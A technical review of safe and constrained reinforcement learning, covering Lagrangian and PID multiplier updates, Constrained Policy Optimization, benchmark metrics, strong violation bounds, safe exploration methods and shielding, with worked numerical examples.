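This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, p swings around 0.3 forever, and the Lagrange multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. The multiplier is highest when the cost has already fallen back to the budget, so it keeps driving the cost down, below the budget.

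Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle delay when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. In larger problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can provide some damping, but they still observed oscillation or overshoot in most environments. In a gradual version of the patrol problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the policy switched about 8,000 episodes after the Lagrange multiplier had crossed the critical value.

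The ordinary price update is what control engineers call integral control, because the price is a running sum of past overruns. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a PID controller, the standard device for tasks such as holding a furnace at a set temperature:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running sum of Δ (kept from going below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the weight of each term.

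Suppose the cost limit is 50 and the cost jumps to 70. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term adds only 0.2 to the Lagrange multiplier per batch. A proportional term with K_P = 0.25 adds 5 immediately and vanishes as soon as the cost returns to 50. In the spring equation, it contributes −K_P p′, which acts as friction. The derivative term can act even earlier, pushing the multiplier up when the cost rises from 30 to 45, which is still under the limit.

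Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO and measured the strong violation over whole training runs, averaging four runs per setting. With the ordinary update, a larger K_I also reduced the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term reduced the strong violation in all four environments over a wide range of K_I. On the four-legged robot's navigation task, adding this term also produced combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary update never reached. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

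The controller must still be tuned to the units of reward, because the right penalty per unit of cost depends on them. Multiplying both rewards in the one-decision example by 10 raises the right penalty from 8 to 80, and a controller tuned for the first problem would be ten times too slow for the second. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically when they scaled the rewards up or down by a factor of 10.

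Sootla and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of PID control when they compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method on a simulated car, in an appendix to *Sauté RL*. PID control lowered the average cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 instead of 64. Across their tasks, they found no significant difference between the methods, even after considerable tuning.

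*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and a worse one when a network assigns a separate multiplier to every state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The paper's experiments, all in simulation, show less oscillation.

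In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) compute one direction of change that raises reward and another that reduces risk, instead of subtracting a weighted penalty for risk from the reward. When the two directions conflict, they remove from each the part that opposes the other and combine what is left. They prove that each update improves both reward and risk if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't cover learners that estimate gradients from samples. On an emergency-braking problem, the policy stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated, with an average shortfall of 1.05% from the optimum.

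### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts a new policy's cost before adopting it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every iteration.

The difficulty is to predict the cost of a policy that has never run. CPO uses a surrogate, an estimate based only on data from the current policy π_k. It looks for the policy π with the highest predicted reward, subject to

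J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

In the expectation, the states s are those that the current policy visits, and the actions a are those that the new policy would choose there. The surrogate would be exact if both policies visited the same states. They usually don't. For example, a robot that learns to run faster also reaches new states. But the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true cost at the current policy, a result restated in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), so it is accurate for small policy changes.

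To keep the changes small, CPO imposes a trust region. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, must be at most δ between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γM/(1 − γ)².

M is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, that results from the new policy's choice of action. The bound applies to each update separately, so the permitted overrun doesn't accumulate across updates.

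The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the permitted overrun is 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound excludes no policy. Reducing the permitted overrun to 1 with the same M would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller. M also shrinks if the two policies are similar in every state, but the trust region only limits their average difference, and a large change in one state is enough to keep M large.

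Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that penalizes each candidate policy for diverging from the current one. With this update, all later policies stay within the cost limit if the first one does. They didn't use it because its steps would be too small in practice when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

Even the looser theorem assumes that the update problem is solved exactly, but the code only approximates the solution. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates all of these from sampled episodes, and it solves part of the resulting equations approximately because an exact solution would take too much computation for a large network. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints, but those estimates can be wrong.

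These errors sometimes produce a policy so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back under the limit. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step to reduce cost. CPO therefore doesn't strictly enforce the limit during training.

Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. In most of their experiments, the cost includes the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, as predicted by a model learned during training. The algorithm then limits an upper bound on the real cost.

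"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its algorithm, CPO, with an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm that used the same trust region. In the tests, a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid learned to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. The first two also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO approximately enforced the cost limit in every environment and followed it almost exactly in the two simplest. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. When the four-legged robot learned to run under the Lagrangian method, at around iteration 350, its cost spiked because the penalty weight was still too low for the new behaviour. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 prevented overruns in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce reward. Most of these comparisons plot the cost with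 the safety margin included, though in a separate test CPO nearly met the limit on the real cost without any margin.

Fixed multipliers did worse, much as the one-decision example suggests. For the four-legged robot, a multiplier of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a multiplier of 5 the robot never earned any reward. CPO doesn't need a fixed multiplier because it calculates a new one from scratch at every update. Its surrogate is exact in the one-decision example because there is only one state, so with exact estimates CPO would move p to 0.3 and stay there.

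### What the benchmarks measure

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for comparing such algorithms. A point-like robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals or press buttons in an arena with randomly placed hazards, and touching a hazard incurs a cost. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in that paper's comparison. CPO's theorem gave little reason to expect CPO to do better, because it permits such large overruns of the cost limit.

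Researchers now often use *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), which sets a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used it for the car experiment in which many episodes exceeded a budget that the average met. They trained each variant five times and tested every trained policy on 1,000 episodes:

| Training method, with a budget of 25 | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
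|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost (plain Lagrangian) | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| The same, with the remaining budget in the state | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| The same, trained on many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on expected excess, trained on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on expected excess, trained on one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

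All five pass the benchmark's test. For the plain Lagrangian method, the figures imply that episodes within the budget have an average cost of about 7. The overall average of 19.2 therefore combines many low-cost episodes with a sizeable minority whose cost is nearly twice the limit. Changing the constraint reduced that minority, but giving the policy information about its remaining budget did not, presumably because a limit on the average doesn't reward using that information.

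In a harder car task, the benchmark's single cost adds up three kinds of harm: entering hazard zones, touching vases and knocking them about. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each kind of harm its own limit and penalty weight. At one setting, the car earned more reward than with a single limit (14.2 against 12.5) and had a lower total cost (12.5 against 17.2).

These figures describe finished policies. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's reward and cost, although the creators of Safety Gym had also proposed averaging the cost over all of training.

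*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports failures during training. In one task, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. CPO dropped the pen an average of 6,667 times per training run, and a Lagrangian method with PID control dropped it 6,629 times. In simulation these failures used only computing time, but a real hand would also have dropped the pen thousands of times. In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 1, CPO accumulated a total cost of 2,715, and its success rate was still only 9%. The PID method's success rate was 8%.

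Mani and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to early failures that make a learner too cautious. In a small gridworld with penalties for entering water, one learner ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It avoided the water but did not consistently reach the goal. Giving learners an estimate of how many steps away the nearest unsafe state might be as an extra input reduced violations and improved performance.

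### Reading a cost curve

Researchers usually plot average cost against training time. A typical curve climbs above the limit, comes down and then levels off at it. This levelling off is evidence that, in this environment, the algorithm has found a penalty on cost that balances cost against reward. It also suggests that the limit is affecting behaviour, because a policy that could earn its full reward at a lower cost would normally settle below the limit. If the cost is something like wear on a motor, where only the total matters, this may be all the designer needs to know about the cost.

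The curve is often an average over neighbouring batches, which can hide a policy that never settles. In the one-decision example, a ten-round moving average would be flat at 0.3, but a designer who froze the policy at a random round would have a 30% chance of getting one that always takes the risk. An average over training runs can also hide a bad run, just as the average over the factory's 100 robots hid the one that always fell.

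Measured costs also have sampling error. In the plain Lagrangian results above, the split between low-cost and high-cost episodes alone implies a standard deviation of about 19. An average over 20 episodes therefore has a standard error of at least 4, so a policy whose true cost is 29 could easily appear to be within the limit. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error from this source falls to about 0.6.

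To measure how much harm occurred during training, the designer needs the area between the curve and the budget line wherever the curve is above the line, calculated from the first batch onward and before any smoothing. The curve's final height doesn't show this harm either. Even the area understates the number of bad episodes, because episodes under the budget offset episodes over it in the same batch.

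To learn what the final policy does, the designer has to freeze it, run new episodes and record the cost of each one. For the plain Lagrangian car, this would show that 29% of episodes exceed the limit, even though the average cost is well below it.

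## Keeping violations low while learning

The average cost of a training run can equal the budget exactly while half of the policies in it exceed the budget. Suppose a learner runs 1,000 episodes with a budget of 1, and the expected cost of its policies alternates between 0 and 2. The differences from the budget are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, and they add up to zero. This sum is the signed violation. The strong violation, which counts only the overruns, is 500. In symbols, it is

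Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d),

where πₖ is the policy in episode k.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely in one episode doesn't make up for crashing the vehicle in the previous one. They add that such cancellation between episodes is more than a weakness of the proofs, because Lagrangian methods do oscillate.

Lost reward can be counted in the same two ways. Regret is the reward a learner loses, over all its episodes, compared with the best policy within the budget. In the one-decision example from the previous section, the learner repeated a cycle of three risky rounds and seven safe ones. Each safe round falls 2.4 short of the optimal reward of 4.4 and each risky round beats it by 5.6, so the signed regret of a cycle is 7 × 2.4 − 3 × 5.6 = 0. Strong regret counts only the shortfalls, so it is 16.8 per cycle.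 *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) proves for a related problem that a policy can beat the optimum only by exceeding the budget, and by at most the Lagrange multiplier times the overrun. In the example, the multiplier is 8 and a risky round exceeds the budget by 0.7, so the limit is 5.6, which is exactly what a risky round gains.

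Theorems in this field usually show that the total violation is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so the average per episode tends to zero. Unlike a bound on signed violation, a bound on strong violation also limits how many policies can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the strong violation is 100 after 10,000 episodes, at most 1,000 policies can have exceeded the budget by 0.1 or more.

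Strong violation is measured from each policy's expected cost, so a bound on it allows individual episodes to exceed the budget, as any limit on average cost does.

### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues proved the first sublinear bounds on both strong regret and strong violation for a primal-dual algorithm, the type that updates a policy and a multiplier in turn. Their algorithm learns a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One is a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The other, (τ/2)λ², pulls the multiplier towards zero. The update of the multiplier becomes

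λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)).

The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update, so old overruns affect it less and less. Together with the entropy bonus, this damps oscillations, like friction on the spring in the previous section.

The leak also introduces an error, because the multiplier λ stays constant only when the cost exceeds the budget by τλ, enough to offset the leak. In the one-decision example, the right multiplier is about 8, so with τ = 0.01 the policy settles at a cost of 0.38 instead of 0.3, and every further episode adds 0.08 to the strong violation. A smaller τ reduces this error but also weakens the damping, so the policy takes longer to settle.

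Müller and colleagues choose τ to balance the two effects. According to Zuo, Wang and He's *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the resulting bound on strong violation grows as K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average violation per episode then shrinks only as K^(−0.07), so cutting it to a tenth would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. This is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm may do much better on a given problem. In Müller and colleagues' small simulations, its strong regret grew sublinearly, while that of algorithms without the extra terms did not.

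### A safety margin that shrinks

Zuo and colleagues reduce the strong violation to a nearly constant total. In episode k, their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a cost of d − εₖ instead of d, where εₖ is a safety margin. In the one-decision example, a margin of 0.08 would cancel the error from the leak and bring the cost back to 0.3. In general, the overrun in episode k is at most

max(0, learning errorₖ + leak errorₖ − εₖ).

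The learning error includes mistakes in the estimated environment and the policy's remaining distance from convergence. When the margin is larger than the two errors combined, the overrun is zero.

Earlier methods with margins only needed the sum of all margins to exceed the sum of all errors. That is enough for signed violation, but for strong violation the margin has to cover the errors in each episode. Zuo and colleagues show that parts of the error shrink as k^(−1/2) and k^(−1/3), while the slowest parts shrink as k^(−1/6). They therefore make the margin shrink as k^(−1/6) too, with a large enough constant factor. The total strong violation then grows at most logarithmically with K.

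The margin lowers the reward. In the one-decision example, the best reward within a budget d is 2 + 8d, so a margin of 0.08 lowers it by 0.64 per episode. Margins proportional to k^(−1/6) add up to about 1.2K^(5/6), and the bound on strong regret is of the same order. (Zuo and colleagues write T^(5/6) because they use T for the number of episodes.) Cutting the average regret to a tenth would therefore take a million times as many episodes. Some other algorithms have bounds of order √K on both strong regret and strong violation, so they would need only a hundred times as many, but only the average of their policies provably converges. With FlexDOME, the policy itself converges. For any small tolerance, Zuo and colleagues give settings under which the policy eventually stays within the budget and earns a reward within that tolerance of the optimum. This matters to a designer who wants to freeze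 the last policy and deploy it.

The constants in the theorem are too large for practical use. The margin starts at 3.6√(T³C) or more, where T is the number of steps in an episode and C depends on the size of the problem. Even if C were 1, the margin for five-step episodes would start at about 40, although no policy's total can exceed 5 in such an episode. Halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. With this smaller margin, FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero, while two competing algorithms oscillated and kept accumulating violations. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't cover the margin they used. The algorithm also needs to know in advance how far below the budget some policy can stay.

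Pandit and colleagues avoid the oscillation in a different way. They study a simpler problem where a supervisor picks one of several existing controllers before each episode, based on conditions such as the payload or the weather forecast. In every round, their algorithm computes the smallest multiplier that brings the estimated cost within the budget, rather than accumulating one from past overruns. If no single multiplier gives the right cost, it mixes two choices. In the one-decision example, it would take the risky action 30% of the time as soon as its estimates were accurate. In tests on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, its strong violation was six to nine times lower than that of methods that accumulate a multiplier.

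### Two worlds that look the same

All of these algorithms may exceed the budget early on, before their estimates are accurate. This is unacceptable in some applications, but a learner can't be safe from the first episode without prior knowledge.

Suppose the delivery robot knows one safe route, worth 6 points, and has never opened a certain door. Behind the door is either a lift shaft or a shortcut worth 10 points. Until the robot opens the door, it observes the same things in both cases, so the probability q that it ever opens the door is also the same. If there is a shaft, q is the probability that the robot falls. If there is a shortcut, 1 − q is the probability that the robot never finds it and so earns 4 points less than it could in every episode. If the designer accepts a 1% risk of a fall over 1,000 episodes, the expected regret when there is a shortcut is at least 0.99 × 4 × 1,000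 = 3,960 points. A better exploration algorithm can't reduce this figure, because the robot can't tell the two cases apart without opening the door.

Without the safe route, the robot can't guarantee its safety. If it has to choose between two unmarked doors, and the shaft may be behind either, then however it chooses, its risk of falling is at least 50% in one of the two cases. This is why Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the learner starts in a safe place. Vignola and colleagues also call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can then count as safe.

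The argument has several premises, and each of them can fail in practice:

- The robot learns nothing about the door except by opening it. A floor plan, a camera, a simulator or experience with similar doors would all help to tell the two worlds apart.
- The designer can't rule out either world. An assumption about the environment, for example that the floor never drops suddenly, may exclude the shaft.
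- One attempt is enough to cause the harm. If the floor behind the door sloped down gradually, the robot could roll in a little way, measure the slope and turn back.
- The designer wants near-optimal reward in both worlds. If the known route is good enough, the robot can leave the door shut.
- The safety requirement covers the whole of training. A CMDP budget usually applies to each episode. If it allows one fall in 100 episodes, and the designer can replace a broken robot, the robot may open the door with a probability of 1% in every episode. It then has a 63% chance of opening it within 100 episodes, and no policy it uses exceeds the budget.

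Most safe exploration methods rely on one or more of these exceptions, so their guarantees are only as reliable as the information or assumption that replaces the missing premise.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

A known policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the budget leaves room for experiments. Suppose each step costs at most 1, so that an episode costs at most T. If the learner runs a completely untested policy with probability p and the known one otherwise, its expected cost is at most (1 − p)c₀ + pT. This stays within the budget as long as

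p ≤ (d − c₀)/(T − c₀).

If the budget is 1, the known policy's cost c₀ is 0.5, and episodes last 100 steps, the learner can try an untested policy in about 0.5% of episodes. If c₀ equaled the budget, the learner couldn't try any policy that might have a higher cost.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the gap d − c₀ more efficiently. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its own episodes. For actions it has rarely tried, it raises the estimated reward to encourage exploration and the estimated cost to discourage policies that might be unsafe. It runs only the known policy until its raised estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. It then solves a linear program for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those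 whose raised cost estimate is within the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has a true expected cost within the budget, so the strong violation is zero. The regret grows as √K/(d − c₀), apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

The amount that the algorithm adds to the estimated cost of a step is

(1 + TS)√(Z/N),

where S is the number of states, N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term. For 20 states, five actions, five steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, Z is about 30. N can't exceed a million, so the algorithm adds at least 0.55 per step, or about 2.8 per episode. With a budget of 1 and a known policy that costs 0.5, the raised estimate would have to fall below 0.75 before the algorithm tried anything else. It would therefore repeat the known policy for all million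 episodes. That satisfies the theorem, but the learner never improves. A practical version would need much tighter estimates.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists but doesn't know which policy it is. Their other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only that policy's cost, c₀. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a shrinking safety margin, and its violation stays below a constant however long it runs. However, the constant limits the signed violation, in which episodes under budget offset episodes over it. With a budget of 1, a learner whose policies alternate between costs of 2 and 0 would satisfy such a bound, because its signed violation never rises above 1, but it would exceed the budget in every other episode. The constant is also very large. In the same 20-state problem, the margin takes roughly 400 billion episodes to fall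 below half the gap, and the proof allows for violations in all of them.

The known policy can also collect all of the data. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) learn only from a behaviour policy that they assume never leaves a safe set of states. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task. It can be a hand-made controller with added randomness, or a neural network that imitates a dataset without unsafe transitions. Because the data contain no accidents, they don't directly show which actions are unsafe, so Lim and colleagues penalize the learned policy for differing from the behaviour policy. They acknowledge that a network trained on safe data may still take actions that lead outside the safe set, so they don't run the imitated policy to collect new data.

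A designer who can tolerate violations during training may only need a guarantee for the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that its algorithm can come within ε of the best reward, while exceeding the budget by at most ε, after on the order of SAT³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per episode. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the minimum needed to learn without a budget. Returning a policy that stays within the budget takes about T²/ζ² times as many episodes, where ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the budget. With T = 5 and ζ = 0.5, that is 100 times as many.

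### Exploring outward from a safe region

A learner can also start from a set of safe places instead of a safe policy. Turchetta and colleagues consider a rover on unfamiliar terrain. The rover knows where each move leads, but it doesn't know which other places are safe. Every place s has a safety score r(s). The rover must stay in places where the score is at least h, and it can take noisy measurements of the score where it stands.

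The rover can infer something about places it hasn't visited because the score varies smoothly. Turchetta and colleagues model it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, the Gaussian process gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for the score at every place. The standard deviation is small near the places that the rover has measured and larger elsewhere. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

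1. It computes a confidence interval for the score at every place, μ(s) ± √β σ(s), with β large enough that all the intervals are correct at once with high probability.
2. It certifies new places. If l(s′) is the lower end of the interval at a place s′ in the safe set, and the score changes by at most L per metre, then every place s with l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h is safe.
3. From the certified places, it keeps only those that the rover can reach from the current safe set and return from without leaving certified ground.
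4. It looks for places in the safe set where a good measurement could certify new ground, and selects the one with the widest interval.
5. It sends the rover there along a safe path, takes a measurement and starts again. It stops when no such place remains or the intervals are narrow enough.

Suppose the rover tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. At the landing site, the confidence interval for the slope is 9 to 15 degrees. Every place within 3 metres must have a slope of at most 15 + 3 × 5 = 30 degrees, so the rover can go there. At the edge of this circle, it measures a slope of 19 to 21 degrees, which certifies another 1.8 metres. Its steps get shorter as it approaches dangerous ground.

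The third step prevents the rover from getting stuck. A hollow may be flat and therefore safe to stand in, but the algorithm leaves it out if the rover can slide down into it and not climb out. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe place. The guarantee doesn't cover exploring a flat plateau behind a steep ridge, which the rover can never visit because every path to it crosses unsafe ground.

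In terms of the two worlds, the smoothness assumption provides a warning before the harm. A cliff breaks that assumption, and so does an L that is too small. If the designer assumed 2 degrees per metre when the true figure was 5, the algorithm would certify everything within 7.5 metres of the landing site, including slopes that could be as steep as 52 degrees. It also never withdraws a certification, because it keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each place.

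A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the same scheme of expanding and returning but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes a fixed amount of time to update. On data from real Martian terrain and in artificial grid worlds, this method found nearly three times as many safe places as a Gaussian-process method, in a fraction of the time and without a violation. However, averaging limits its accuracy. If the average covers a radius of 0.5 metres and the slope changes by up to 5 degrees per metre, the interval can't become narrower than ±2.5 degrees, however many measurements the rover takes.

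Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover visits only safe states throughout the run. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. But the rover must know the exact effect of every action, which is rarely possible for a car on a slippery road or a robot in contact with objects.

### Learning the dynamics safely

When the effects of actions are unknown, the learner needs a model of the dynamics and a measure of how wrong that model might be. Berkenkamp and colleagues took this approach in 2017 with a method based on stability guarantees. ActSafe, published by As and colleagues in 2025, applies it to CMDPs. As Vignola and colleagues describe it, ActSafe first explores without regard to reward, under a pessimistic cost constraint, and then switches to maximizing reward. In theory, the constraint should hold for the worst dynamics compatible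 with the data. Finding that worst case is generally intractable, so ActSafe approximates it and loses the theoretical guarantee.

Vignola and colleagues' own algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), replaces the worst case with a finite sample. The system moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = f*(xₜ, aₜ) + wₜ,

where x is the state, a the action, w random noise and f* an unknown function. Before training, SBSRL draws M candidate functions from a Gaussian process. In each episode, it looks for a policy whose expected cost is below the budget under every one of the candidates. If there are enough of them, at least one is within a small distance ζ of f* with high probability. The algorithm doesn't need to know which one, because its policy has to be safe under all of them. To allow for the remaining difference, it lowers the budget by

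Δ = ζ√n T²c_max/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, c_max the highest cost of a step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After each episode, it updates its confidence intervals for f* and clips the candidates to fit inside them. As the intervals shrink, more policies pass the test.

To collect useful data, SBSRL also requires each policy to visit states and actions where the model's total uncertainty reaches a threshold. Other methods add an exploration bonus to the reward, and the designer has to tune its size. SBSRL's requirement changes nothing if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it any more, there is little left to learn, so the algorithm drops the requirement and returns the best safe policy.

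The safety theorem needs three assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The designer has a prior model of the dynamics and knows a bound B on its error, in a norm that also measures how smooth the error is.
- At least one policy stays below the budget by a fixed margin under every dynamics function that the prior model allows.

The last two contain the prior knowledge that is necessary according to the two-worlds argument. Together they mean that the designer can identify a safe policy before the first episode. If the model is also smooth and learnable at a certain rate, a further theorem shows that SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. This policy is nearly optimal only among those that the learner can reach from the initial safe policies through gradual changes that all remain safe. A better policy may lie beyond an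 unsafe region, like the plateau behind the ridge.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. For episodes of 100 steps with four state variables, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, the budget is reduced by 200,000ζ. To keep this reduction to 0.5, one candidate must match the true dynamics to within 0.0000025 everywhere. The required number of candidates also grows exponentially with n and B². With four state variables, B = 2 and a 1% risk of error, it is at least 14,000, and far more once the formula includes the accuracy requirement. Vignola and colleagues used 30 candidates in their experiments with Gaussian processes, and they report that far fewer than the theorem requires were enough in practice.

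### A guarantee inside a guarantee

The safety theorem for SBSRL has the form

P(J_C(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n) ≥ 1 − 2δ.

Like the guarantee of Mestres and colleagues, the theorem limits a policy's average cost over its possible episodes, and the limit holds with a certain probability over the learning process. Here, that process includes the learner's random draw of candidates. With δ = 0.005, at least 99% of training runs never use a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. The theorem doesn't limit the expected cost in the remaining runs, which make up at most 1%.

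Even when the 99% guarantee holds, single episodes can far exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 15 and every policy has a cost of zero in 99% of its episodes and 1,500 in the remaining 1%. Each policy has an expected cost of exactly 15, so the guarantee holds and the strong violation is zero. Yet over 75 episodes, the learner has a 53% chance of at least one episode with a cost 100 times the budget. Vignola and colleagues state that their result limits expected cost, not the cost of every episode, and they leave limits on individual states for future work. The zero violation of OptPess-LP also applies only to expected cost.

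### The race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. In five training runs per task, SBSRL stayed within its cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the model's average prediction exceeded it in both tasks. This supports the central idea that a policy should be safe under many plausible models instead of one best guess. To save time, the experiments drew new random dynamics at every step instead of keeping each candidate function fixed. The theorems don't cover this shortcut.

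They then used a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres but not a serious crash. Because of delays in the steering and the motion-tracking cameras, the model needed recent measurements as well as the current one, 45 numbers in all. This was too many for a Gaussian process, so Vignola and colleagues replaced it with five neural networks trained to predict the car's motion. They describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems don't cover.

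The prior knowledge came from 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving at that rate, recorded under a policy that was safe but slow to earn reward. Starting from these data, the car trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the original policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training.

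The result shows that a real, fast-moving machine can improve by trial and error without first crashing often, at least when it starts from good data. It gives weaker evidence about rare accidents, because if each of the 225 episodes had carried an independent 1% risk of a serious crash, there would have been a 10% chance of seeing none.

In further tests on simulated robots, SBSRL again met its cost limits in every episode of 25 runs per task. The initial dataset in these tests came from a policy that could be unsafe, so counting violations from the first online episode leaves out any that happened while that policy was collecting the data.

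## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

SBSRL and OptPess-LP check before an episode whether a policy is safe enough to run. A shield, also called a safety filter, checks each action just before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. It can be used with any policy, including the random behaviour of a learner in its first episode. The two-worlds argument still applies, so a shield needs prior knowledge, which usually comes from a model of the environment.

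### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out every second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so a learner has to find out how to operate the valve with the least energy, while the shield handles only the safety rules.

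The designer first writes a model of everything that affects safety. For the tank, the model covers the water level and the valve, and allows any flow within the stated ranges. It contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It may include behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must not omit anything the tank can do.

Next, the designer states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the overflow rule is G(level < 100). The rule that a newly closed valve stays closed is

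G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

A program combines the model and the rules into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve setting. The program works backwards to find the dangerous states. It starts with those that already break a rule, adds every state from which the environment can force the controller into a dangerous one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, the controller has an action that keeps it in the region, whatever the environment does.

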